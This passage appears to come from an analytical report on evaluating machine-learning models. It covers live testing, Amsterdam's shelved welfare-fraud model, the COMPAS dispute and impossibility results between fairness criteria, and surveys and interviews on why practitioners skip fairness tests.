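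Practitioners elsewhere report disappointments like Booking.com's. In *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems*, Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023) analysed interviews with 36 people who build such systems. Several said their models had done worse in use than in offline tests. One explained that a more accurate recommendation engine may not raise revenue if it recommends low-profit products. Another worked on a search engine where improving one component did not always improve the results, because other components also affected them.

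Some teams tried to solve this by simulating the live system, but the simulations had errors of their own. One team assumed its data would be available immediately, but the data arrived late, so the model had to predict further ahead than planned. These accounts are better evidence of how offline tests go wrong than of how often they do. More than a third of the interviewees worked for one consultancy, and people who agree to discuss quality problems may have had more of them than others.

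Practitioners consider it important to test and monitor models in use but often do not do so, according to *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The paper combines 50 interview and survey studies covering at least 4,758 responses from practitioners.

### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

The city of Amsterdam did much of what advocates of fairness testing recommend, but its project still had problems. The city wanted a model to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation, with less bias than its caseworkers and fewer investigations overall. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project, using results that the city calculated for the reporters from its own records.

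The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which directly stated gender or ethnicity. It learned from past investigations, which created two problems. The label "investigation-worthy" was a caseworker's judgement, and the city admitted that it was open to interpretation. More than half of the training examples had that label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

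Precision falls as positives become rarer, so a model tested on data where positives are overrepresented can look much better than it will in use. For example, a model might flag 60% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of the rest. Two-thirds of its flags are correct if half of all applications deserve investigation, but only 13% are correct if 7% do.

The city first ran its model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To measure fairness, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

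Engineers then reweighted the training examples. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. They did the reverse for the other applications. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared in testing.

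From June to August 2023, the city used the adjusted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, but investigators were barely more likely to find a problem than under the old process. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

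Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold would have fixed the excess of investigations, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of the reversal may be due to chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, a rate 22% higher for women. With 400 applicants of each sex, a gap at least that large would appear about a fifth of the time even if the true rates were equal. The city would need about 2,000 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

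The earlier tests were useful because they found a large bias before it could hurt anyone. But the engineers had corrected the gap in one set of past applications, and the correction did not reliably carry over to new ones. The live pilot was also needed to show that the model failed at its main purpose, because an accurate count of extra investigations requires a realistic flow of applications.

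Some critics thought the city should not score welfare applicants at all. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate, thought technical adjustments could not remove the risk to welfare recipients' rights. A live test cannot settle whether the city should score applicants.

### Testing a live model without harming people

There are good reasons to test models offline first and reject weak ones there, because during a live test the model's mistakes affect real people. In Amsterdam, an investigator could demand a flagged applicant's bank statements or visit their home. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that discrimination can only really be established after it has occurred. Even in online shopping, Wang and colleagues warn, a bad model can make customers lose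 trust in a company, and each experiment needs so many users that a team can test only a few models.

A silent trial removes most of the remaining risk. The team runs the model on new cases as they arrive but hides the output from the people making decisions, then compares the output with what happened. This can reveal late data, a changed population or a badly chosen threshold. Amsterdam's first test was similar but used past applications. Investigators re-examined the applications that the model flagged, which let the city count false alarms but not the problems that the model missed. A team needs to check a random sample of unflagged cases to estimate the missed problems as well.

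A silent trial cannot show how people will respond to the model. Doctors may ignore its alerts or trust them too much, and patients may not answer the clinic's letters. The team has to let people use the model to find out, and releasing it in stages limits the damage if it fails. The clinic might begin with 300 patients and stop if serious errors appeared. If none did, it could be fairly confident that the true rate of serious errors was below about 1%, since the upper limit is roughly 3/n when there are no errors in n cases. But only about 60 of those patients would belong to group B, for whom the limit would be 5%. The clinic could recruit more people from group B at each stage so that it knew enough about them before expanding the release.

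Neither method shows whether the model is better than the process it replaces. To find out, a team can randomly assign cases to the model or the existing process and compare the results. Amsterdam's pilot replaced the old process entirely, so the city had no current results from caseworkers to compare with the model's. Random assignment would have provided them and exposed only half as many applicants to the model. Refusing to test a replacement, however, leaves people subject to the existing process's faults. In Amsterdam, caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men.

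A team can compare two versions of a model using fewer customers if it focuses on the cases where the versions disagree, as Booking.com does. Suppose two versions treat 5% of customers differently, and the new one raises bookings among them by two percentage points. Averaged over all customers, the gain is 0.1 points. Analysing just the 5% requires about one-twentieth as much traffic to detect the same effect, if bookings vary about as much in that group as in the rest. Amazon mixed the results of two ranking models into one list and recorded which model's products each shopper bought. This method is much more sensitive than showing each model's results to separate shoppers.

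Random assignment also solves a problem with ordinary monitoring, which can make a useful model look inaccurate after release. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the records will show a false alarm. The hospital can avoid this problem by introducing the alerts on randomly chosen wards first and comparing deaths between those wards and the rest. Deaths are a better outcome for this trial than the number of alerts doctors follow, because doctors could follow every alert without saving anyone.

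## Which fairness criterion to test when they conflict

Amsterdam judged its welfare model by how often it wrongly flagged people in each group. Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill. A model can pass one of these fairness criteria and fail the other. When groups have different base rates, any useful model has to fail at least one of the common criteria, so a team has to decide which matter most.

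### The main criteria

Let Y = 1 if a person is truly positive, D = 1 if the model flags them, and G be their group. Four common criteria each require a probability to be the same for every group g:

- demographic parity (equal selection rates): P(D = 1 | G = g)
- equal opportunity (equal recall): P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = g)
- equalized odds (equal recall and equal false positive rates): P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = g), both for y = 1 and for y = 0
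- predictive parity (equal precision): P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = g)

Calibration within groups applies to the score R instead of the decision. It requires P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r for every score r and every group g. If the scores are ratings from 1 to 10, or anything else that isn't a probability, researchers ask only that people with the same score be equally likely to be positive in every group.

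Individual fairness compares people instead of groups, and requires a model to treat similar people similarly. One way to write this is

|R(x) − R(x′)| ≤ k × d(x, x′)

where d measures how different two people are for the task and k is a constant. Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, give the example of a 2004 experiment in which researchers answered American job advertisements with invented CVs. They assigned the names at random, and CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The difficulty lies in choosing d when people differ in more than a name, like the exam candidates with and without coaching.

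### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a score from 1 to 10 that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It does not take race as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. It counted defendants who scored 5 or more as flagged. The table is calculated from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

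| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (flagged) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Recall | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among people who were arrested again, COMPAS had given low scores to 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants.

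Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the proper test was predictive parity, which COMPAS roughly satisfied. Other researchers defended the score because it was calibrated by race. For example, *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

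ProPublica and Northpointe were each right by the criterion they had chosen. ProPublica measured how many of the people who were not arrested again had been flagged by COMPAS, which matters to a defendant who will not reoffend. A judge reading the score wants to know how likely a flagged person is to be arrested again, so Northpointe's measure, the share of flagged people who were, is more relevant to the judge.

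ProPublica and Northpointe also argued about the data. ProPublica defended its choices in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, but *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake. ProPublica had kept some reoffenders it should have excluded, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This barely affected the error rates central to ProPublica's argument, but it inflated precision. Correcting the mistake would lower overall precision from 61% to about 52% if the error rates stayed the same.

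### Why error rates and precision conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' criteria were incompatible in this population. In a group of n people with base rate b,

true positives = n × b × recall

false positives = n × (1 − b) × false positive rate

The ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − precision)/precision. Substituting the two expressions into that ratio gives

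false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates therefore have to differ. Suppose a model has a precision and a recall of 80% in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 500 | 200 |
| True positives (recall 80%) | 400 | 160 |
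| False positives (precision 80%) | 100 | 40 |
| Truly negative | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A truly negative person is four times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate. The developers could raise the other group's false positive rate to 20%, but the model would then flag 160 of that group's negative members, and precision there would fall to 50%.

The identity also helps explain the COMPAS figures. The term b/(1 − b) is about 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal precision and recall, the false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9 because recall was also higher for Black defendants, and their slightly higher precision only partly offset this.

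Chouldechova worked out what such gaps would mean if courts punished flagged defendants more harshly. If a flag added 30 days in jail, the average extra time among people who would not reoffend would be 30 days multiplied by the false positive rate, so Black defendants in this group would spend about six days longer in jail than white defendants. Among people who would reoffend, Black defendants would also spend about six days longer on average, because of the gap in recall.

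Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores, which applies before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Truly positive people have the same average score, s₁, in both groups.
- Truly negative people have the same average score, s₀, in both groups.

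If a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals the group's base rate, so

b = b × s₁ + (1 − b) × s₀

which rearranges to b × (1 − s₁) = (1 − b) × s₀. Both groups have the same s₁ and s₀. If their base rates differ, the equation can hold for both only if s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which means that the score predicts every case perfectly.

The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. Equal base rates also remove the conflict in Chouldechova's identity, as does a precision of 100%, because a model without false positives has a false positive rate of zero in every group. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all the criteria but don't guarantee that a model will. One way to satisfy them is to give everyone the same score, which is useless.

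### How severe the conflict is in practice

Few teams need exact equality. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, and recall is 80% in both. A model could have false positive rates of 20% and 16% and precisions of 80% and 77%, so a team that accepts gaps of up to five points could satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. If the second group's base rate were 20% instead, with recall and the first group's results unchanged, the gap in either false positive rate or precision would be at least about 11 points.

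Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates, but a looser tolerance rules out fewer models. In the newsletter article *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*, davidhoze cites a 2023 paper by Bell and colleagues on tolerances of 2% to 10%, and judges the conflict weaker in practice than people had feared. That judgment fits the arithmetic when base rates are fairly close or the model is very accurate.

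COMPAS is a harder case. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, precision would be about 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova notes that courts could move towards equal error rates by using a different cut-off for each group. But matching white defendants' false positive rate while also keeping precision equal, at 59%, would reduce recall for Black defendants from 72% to about 30%.

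To estimate the harm to public safety, Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a new model on 3,377 of the Broward County defendants to predict arrests for violent crime, then simulated detaining 30% of defendants. Detaining those with the highest scores meant detaining 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it meant detaining 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

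They then required equal rates and chose the best separate thresholds:

| Requirement | Detainees who would otherwise be released | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

These downsides are large enough to matter, but they depend on every rule detaining the same number of people. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a county could also give released defendants more support or replace detention with supervision.

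### The case against equalising error rates

Some critics think equal error rates are the wrong goal. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) argues that enforcing such criteria can harm the people they are meant to protect.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues use diabetes screening as their main example. They estimated each person's risk from age, weight relative to height, and race, using health-survey data on about 15,000 American adults. Doctors can justify screening anyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, a rule that would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, it would screen 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans, so it violates both demographic parity and equalized odds.

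To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Members of both groups would be worse off, because Asian Americans with a risk of 2% would miss a worthwhile test and white Americans with a risk of 1.2% would have one that wasn't worthwhile.

The gap arises because a false positive rate is an average over everyone without the disease, including people far from the threshold. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. The gap can occur even when base rates are equal. Suppose everyone in one group has a 10% risk, while in another group half have a 2% risk and half have 18%. With a threshold of 15%, doctors would flag nobody in the first group and 46% of the healthy people in the second, although they judged everyone by the same standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost all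 distributions of risk, the best single threshold produces unequal selection rates and unequal false positive rates.

This argument against equalising error rates is strong for diabetes screening, where the person tested also gets the benefit. It is weaker for detention, because a defendant who would not reoffend loses their freedom for other people's safety. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, an earlier version of the paper, reply that victims of violent crime usually know the offender, so most of the benefit goes to the defendant's own community, but that benefit doesn't compensate a wrongly detained defendant.

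Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that the harm done by an error may also differ between people. As at the clinic, the best threshold depends on these harms. If preventing a crime does five times as much good as detention does harm, a court should detain people with a risk of at least 20%. If detention does twice as much harm to members of one group, perhaps because they are more likely to lose their homes, the threshold for them should be 40%.

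Another reply is that recorded outcomes such as arrests may be biased. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 40% of people in each of two groups reoffended, but police arrested three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other, the recorded base rates would be 30% and 20%. Policing alone would then have created the difference in base rates that makes the criteria conflict.

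Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise this problem and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less affected by it. Equalising error rates would not solve the problem, since those rates come from the same arrest records.

Requiring only approximate equality also reduces the harm. The gap in diabetes screening rates was 12 points, so limiting it to 10 would require only small changes to the thresholds. A loose limit can still force some bad decisions, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues maintain that their critique applies in spirit.

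The critique applies mainly to forcing a model to satisfy a criterion. A team can still measure the gap in error rates without changing any decisions, then investigate whether the gap comes from real differences in risk, poor data or biased labels.

### How to choose

The choice depends first on whom each error harms. If a flag leads to punishment or an intrusive investigation, the team should compare false positive rates, because they measure how often the model flags innocent people. If a flag leads to help, such as a medical test or extra care, the team should compare recall, because people the model misses go without that help.

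The same figures can therefore support opposite conclusions. Chouldechova mentions another American risk score, the PCRA, which is meant to guide efforts to reduce reoffending. If courts similarly used COMPAS to offer drug treatment or job training instead of to decide on detention, white defendants would have the stronger complaint, because low scores would deny help to 48% of white reoffenders, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

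| Use of the model | Most harmful error | Compare first |
|---|---|---|
| Detention or fraud investigation | Flagging an innocent person | False positive rate |
| Disease screening or extra care | Missing someone who needs help | Recall |
| A risk score that a judge or doctor reads | Misstating one group's risk | Calibration within groups |
| Hiring based on biased past decisions | Rejecting people whom the records undervalue | Selection rate |

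Checking calibration can reveal problems that a team can fix. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with 65% of men. A judge who treated women and men with the same score alike would hold women to a stricter standard. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but ProPublica found that Broward County did not use it.

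Calibration alone is not enough, however. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. He detains anyone with a risk above 30%, and 20% of defendants in each racial group reoffend. He uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores them for white defendants and gives them all a risk of 20%. The scores are calibrated, yet he never detains a white defendant. Comparing error rates would expose the scheme. If a quarter of Black defendants had a risk of 40%, he would detain 19% of the Black defendants who would not reoffend and none of the white ones.

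If the team doesn't trust the labels, it should look for a better prediction target before choosing among criteria that depend on them. Demographic parity compares selection rates, which don't use recorded outcomes, so biased labels cannot distort the comparison itself. Chouldechova thinks it suits hiring and admissions, where the law may require something like it (American regulators use a rough four-fifths rule), but finds it hard to justify for predicting reoffending. It would also be a poor goal for disease screening if the disease were really twice as common in one group. An employer could also satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in another, as long as it selected the same share of each.

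The team should choose its main criterion, like its metric, before it sees the results. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked 24 machine-learning practitioners to choose among three models for detecting abusive comments, the fairness metrics they saw affected which model they considered fair. The study was small, but it suggests that a team could settle on a favourable criterion without noticing.

The team should still report the other criteria, since selection rates, recall, false positive rates and precision all come from the same four counts for each group. A conflict between criteria is a poor reason to skip them, as model X shows. Groups A and B have the same base rate, so neither impossibility result forces the model's gaps in selection rate, recall and precision. The clinic should start with recall, since a flag leads to medical help. It may find that the model has less useful information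 about group B, for example because doctors ordered fewer blood tests for them. Better data could then raise both recall and precision in group B without making the model worse for group A.

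## Why teams leave these tests out

A team that knows each patient's group can calculate recall for group B with a single division, but most practitioners whom researchers have interviewed don't do such calculations. There are four common explanations, each of which calls for a different remedy: developers don't know about these tests, they get no time or reward for running them, the tools are poor, or they lack data on people's groups or permission to use it.

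### How often teams run fairness checks

Public code and documentation are useful evidence because they don't depend on people's accounts of their own work. Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, read the test code of 11 open-source projects and sorted the tests by the property they checked. Bias and fairness accounted for 6% in recommendation systems and 3.9% in computer vision. These low shares are weak evidence of neglect. A project may need hundreds of tests for its code but only one table for fairness, and the team might produce that table in a separate analysis it never publishes.

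*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model to explain their choice of metrics and groups. Many developers now publish such cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, but only 21,902 of the site's 55,280 models had a card with any text in July 2022, according to *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023).

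Estimates of how many model cards discuss bias vary widely. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reports that 35% of models have documentation that discusses bias or ethics. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards covered in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), over 90% gave evaluation metrics and about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially. A personal project, *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, found a section on risk, bias or safety in only 15–20% of cards, up from 10% three years earlier. The choice of models probably explains much of the variation. All these figures overstate how many developers publish a fairness test, because a card can include a warning that a model may be biased without giving any test results.

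American hospitals report far more checking. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a national survey that just over half of hospitals answered. The table covers hospitals that use predictive models.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
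| Checked only some or a few models for bias | 29% | 17% |

The share of hospitals that checked any model for bias rose only from 73% to 74%. The improvement came from hospitals checking more of their models. Healthcare Dive reported that less than half of hospitals evaluated their models for bias in 2023, which seems to exclude the 29% that checked some of them.

These figures may be too optimistic. One person, typically the chief information officer, answered for each hospital and could say yes whether the test was thorough or cursory. In 2024, 21% of respondents did not know whether their hospital checked for bias.

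### Interviews with practitioners in 2025

Interviews give a better picture of what people mean when they say they check for fairness. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 people, including engineers, researchers, data scientists and managers, whose projects covered 23 countries. They had six months to 18 years of experience. The interviews averaged 45 minutes and covered how each person defined, documented and tested fairness, and what happened when it competed with other goals.

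| Topic | Answer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating fairness | Little or no evaluation | 12 |
| | Ordinary performance metrics as a stand-in | 11 |
| | Explicit fairness metrics | 3 |
| Fairness against performance, usability and deadlines | Left out of the decision | 16 |
| | Negotiable | 6 |
| | A core value | 4 |
| Fairness against new features | Features come first | 16 |
| | Fairness comes first or is equal | 5 |
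| | Never considered | 3 |
| | Depends on the feature | 2 |

The counts for evaluating fairness are approximate. Boufaied and colleagues give 12, 11 and 3 in their main results, but 8, 16 and 2 in their list of the metrics people used. A person could also count towards more than one answer. But in both sets of figures, at most three people used an explicit fairness metric, such as equalized odds or calibration by group.

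The 11 people who relied on ordinary metrics used accuracy, F1 and similar scores calculated over the whole test set. One researcher said that a model trained on COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. Another participant compared false positives between groups, but also named F1 as a fairness metric.

The 26 interviewees were volunteers, recruited through personal contacts and a call on LinkedIn. Even if they had been a random sample of practitioners, the true share using fairness metrics could be between about 4% and 29%. The recruitment messages did not mention fairness, so the group should be more typical than one made up of people interested in the subject. But the interviewers explained fairness to anyone unfamiliar with it, so some later answers may reflect that explanation more than the person's usual work.

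Boufaied and colleagues saw no meaningful differences by role, seniority or region among their 26 interviewees, and inferred that the problem affects the whole industry. That may be true, but so small a sample is poor evidence for it. Even a comparison of two equal groups of 13 could reliably detect only differences of about 50 percentage points or more.

In *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, De Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) found similar habits among 22 people they interviewed at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. The interviewees worked on four projects, including a sign-language translator and a face recognition system, and mostly improvised their tests. Some photographed people with different skin tones and watched how the program responded, while others created artificial examples of under-represented people. One person used accuracy, recall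 and precision to make sure there were "no apparent biases", but a colleague warned that accuracy can hide poor performance on unbalanced data.

Data scientists and programmers did most of this testing, with little involvement from the company's professional software testers. The interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes and came from a single company. The two studies also share an author, so they are not fully independent.

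### Lack of knowledge

Some practitioners don't know about fairness tests. One of the 26 said they had never heard of fairness before, and several others confused it with accuracy at first.

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, tested whether an introduction to fairness changes what people do. In 2022 they asked 30 practitioners to work through developing a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The ten who had no practical experience with fairness then took a tutorial on one of two fairness toolkits (free code packages for measuring and reducing gaps between groups) and worked on a second model, which predicted who would use medical services heavily.

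Before the tutorial, the ten participants rarely thought about fairness in their model's output. Afterwards they discussed possible unfairness, compared fairness metrics and looked for ways to reduce gaps. This is good evidence that ignorance was part of the problem. But it isn't the whole problem, because some people with long experience of machine learning and none of fairness split their results by group without prompting.

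Knowing how to test for fairness also doesn't guarantee that a team will do it. The best-equipped person in the study by Boufaied and colleagues, a data science manager, used several fairness metrics and documented results by gender, age and region. The manager still said that "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement, it would be deprioritized".

### Lack of tools

A shortage of software is an unlikely reason. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) identifies 62 free fairness tools, half of which can both detect and reduce bias. Only 32% had any code changes in the previous year, which may put off companies that want reliable support. But about 20 tools were still active, and a developer can calculate recall by group without any of them.

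Mim and colleagues (2025) say in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* that many practitioners don't know fairness tools exist. Others may struggle to choose among the options. The paper reports that AI Fairness 360, a toolkit from IBM, has more than 70 metrics, which are of little help to a developer who doesn't know which error does the most harm.

Staff at the South American company complained about missing tools and unclear metrics, but they worked on images, text and simulations, where testing by group can require new recordings or photographs. The complaint is much weaker for a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a table of records.

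### Lack of data or permission

Boufaied and colleagues heard about problems with data more often than any other difficulty. Twelve people said these problems made it hard to identify or apply fairness, while four mentioned unclear definitions and metrics. One software engineer could see only about 40% of the data held by organisations such as banks.

The count of 12 probably overstates how often missing group data prevents a test, because it includes messy data and imbalanced outcomes, such as more ill people than healthy ones. These problems can make a model worse, but teams can still compare groups. The obstacle to comparing them is having no record of who belongs to which group, or no right to use that record, and teams can sometimes get around that with surveys, estimates or an outside body.

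Hospital records usually include each patient's age and sex, so a hospital that has checked a model's accuracy could use the same data to compare its accuracy for men and women. Yet in 2024, 71% of hospitals checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and only 57% did so for bias. Missing demographic data cannot easily explain all of that 14-point difference.

### Lack of time and reward

When Boufaied and colleagues asked about obstacles to fairness, only one person named a lack of time. When they asked how people weighed fairness against performance, usability and deadlines, 16 of the 26 said fairness played no part in the decision. The second question may have prompted people to mention deadlines. Even so, the contrast suggests that many teams leave out fairness tests because nobody has asked for them, rather than because they run out of time.

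An engineer in Ecuador had seen a model trained on American data repeatedly make mistakes on Black people. The engineer's company had a team to create and label extra data, and tried to balance the number of examples. But its main concern was performance, so it did not measure fairness and could not know whether the extra data had made the model fairer.

Skipping the test can make sense for a team that is judged only on its deadline. Suppose a fairness check takes two days and has a 30% chance of finding a gap that takes 20 days to fix. The expected delay is

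2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8 days

Making the check instant would reduce the expected delay only to 6 days, because most of the delay comes from having to act on a bad result. Most of the benefit goes to people outside the team. A team that skips the check avoids the delay unless someone later discovers the omission and holds the team responsible.

Participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues described the same incentives. Their employers often set no requirements about harm, and several people worked on the problem as volunteers. Many could report a harm but could not stop a release, because whoever had requested the model made the final decision. Some thought developers should be responsible for finding harms, while others thought managers or an ethics committee should be. When responsibility is this unclear, a check can be left out even if everyone thinks it is worthwhile.

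Money also affects whether teams run these tests. Healthcare Dive reported that hospitals were more likely to check models for both accuracy and bias if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. Having more staff time could explain this, but these hospitals probably also have more expertise and better data.

Each of the four explanations is true of some teams, but interviews cannot establish how many teams each one applies to. Lack of reward is the most convincing general explanation, because it also explains why people who have the knowledge, tools and data still skip the test.

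### What has persisted since 2019

Earlier studies found many of the same problems. Holstein and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. According to Boufaied and colleagues' summary, researchers focused on removing bias from algorithms, while practitioners cared more about collecting data and had to audit their models with limited demographic information.

Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people about responsible AI work inside organisations. They found that this work often depended on individuals' efforts because companies provided too little support. Madaio and colleagues (2022) interviewed 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies about disaggregated evaluation. The teams struggled to choose metrics, decide which groups to compare and collect suitable data. Business pressures also led them to put paying customers ahead of marginalised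 groups.

Missing data, unclear metrics and reliance on motivated individuals all came up again in the 2025 interviews. Ten of the 26 interviewees said their organisations had no official documentation of fairness requirements, and only four said that managers or other leaders helped interpret them. Because the studies used different participants and questions, they can show that the problems persist but not whether they have become less common. The hospital survey, which used similar questions in two successive years, did find an improvement.

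### How unsuitable metrics become defaults

Ignorance and poor incentives also help explain why teams choose the wrong metric. Accuracy is often the easiest choice. In scikit-learn, a classifier's built-in score is its accuracy, and the standard search for the best model settings uses that score unless the developer names another. A developer who keeps this score and the default threshold of 0.5 gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, perhaps without realising it.

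Developers can easily change these settings if they know why they should. Balayn and colleagues noticed that participants with little experience of machine learning did not consider the limits of accuracy. One practitioner described people using precision and recall "at random without knowing the actual meaning", and expected the same to happen with fairness metrics.

Courses can list metrics without teaching students how to choose among them. Four participants had taken courses on the ethics of machine learning that introduced toolkits, but they raised no harms during the exercise. A fifth, who had learned from practical cases, identified several. Five people are far too few to show how the subject should be taught, but the difference is plausible because a practical case makes students ask who an error would hurt.

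Benchmarks also keep old metrics in use, because a researcher who wants to compare a new model with ten earlier ones has to report the metric that the earlier papers used. The next researcher has eleven papers to match. A metric can therefore stay in use even if everyone in the field knows it is poor, which may be one reason most of the contest organisers in Opitz's survey gave no argument for theirs. Researchers can break this pattern by reporting a better metric alongside the old one.

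Managers who want a single figure add to the pressure. A table with five groups and four metrics has 20 numbers, and a manager may not know which should stop a release. Boufaied and colleagues noticed that their participants focused on meeting clients' needs and delivering models with high scores, usually F1. That is only indirect evidence about managers, and nobody has measured how much library settings, courses, benchmarks and managers each contribute. A manager who insists on one figure could at least ask for the lowest recall of any group, provided the groups are not too small.

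### Which remedies change what teams do

Toolkits make fairness tests faster and help developers explain the results to colleagues who don't write code. But they can encourage box-ticking. In the study by Balayn and colleagues, 12 of the 30 practitioners either calculated every available metric without asking which ones suited the task, or declared a model satisfactory once an arbitrarily chosen metric reached a certain value.

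| Experience with fairness | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 |
| Some | 4 of 9 |
| Extensive | 2 of 11 |

Experienced people seem to have used the toolkits more carefully, although the groups were small and probably differed in other ways. Written guidance does not always help. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports that Fairlearn has guides on when to use each metric, but Balayn and colleagues observed that practitioners sometimes overlooked Fairlearn's warnings.

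The tutorial in the same study is the best evidence for training, but it has serious limits. All ten beginners took it, so there was no comparison group, and they worked on the second model immediately afterwards. The interviewers' questions may have had as much effect as the toolkit. One participant said the discussion had changed their view more than the software had. The study also recruited partly through the toolkits' online channels, and many participants wanted to learn about harms. Employees required to attend might respond less well.

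Discussion may be the more useful part of training. All ten participants who had learned about fairness through contact with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines judged metrics by how well they suited the case. Of those who had learned mainly from code, half simply looked at all the metrics. People who seek out such contact may have been more thoughtful to begin with, which could explain part of the difference.

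Boufaied and colleagues recommend mandatory training for all staff, clear policies and regular checks. Training should help people who think 80% accuracy makes a model fair. It would do much less for a team that already understands fairness but skips the tests to meet a client's deadline.

The evidence is weakest for checklists and documentation templates. In 2020, Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners, but did not test whether it changed the products they released. The data science manager's company included fairness in its planning templates and model cards, and was one of the few whose staff reported measuring fairness properly. But other work still took priority when fairness was not a product requirement. A template can prompt a team to run a test, but someone also needs the authority to delay a release.

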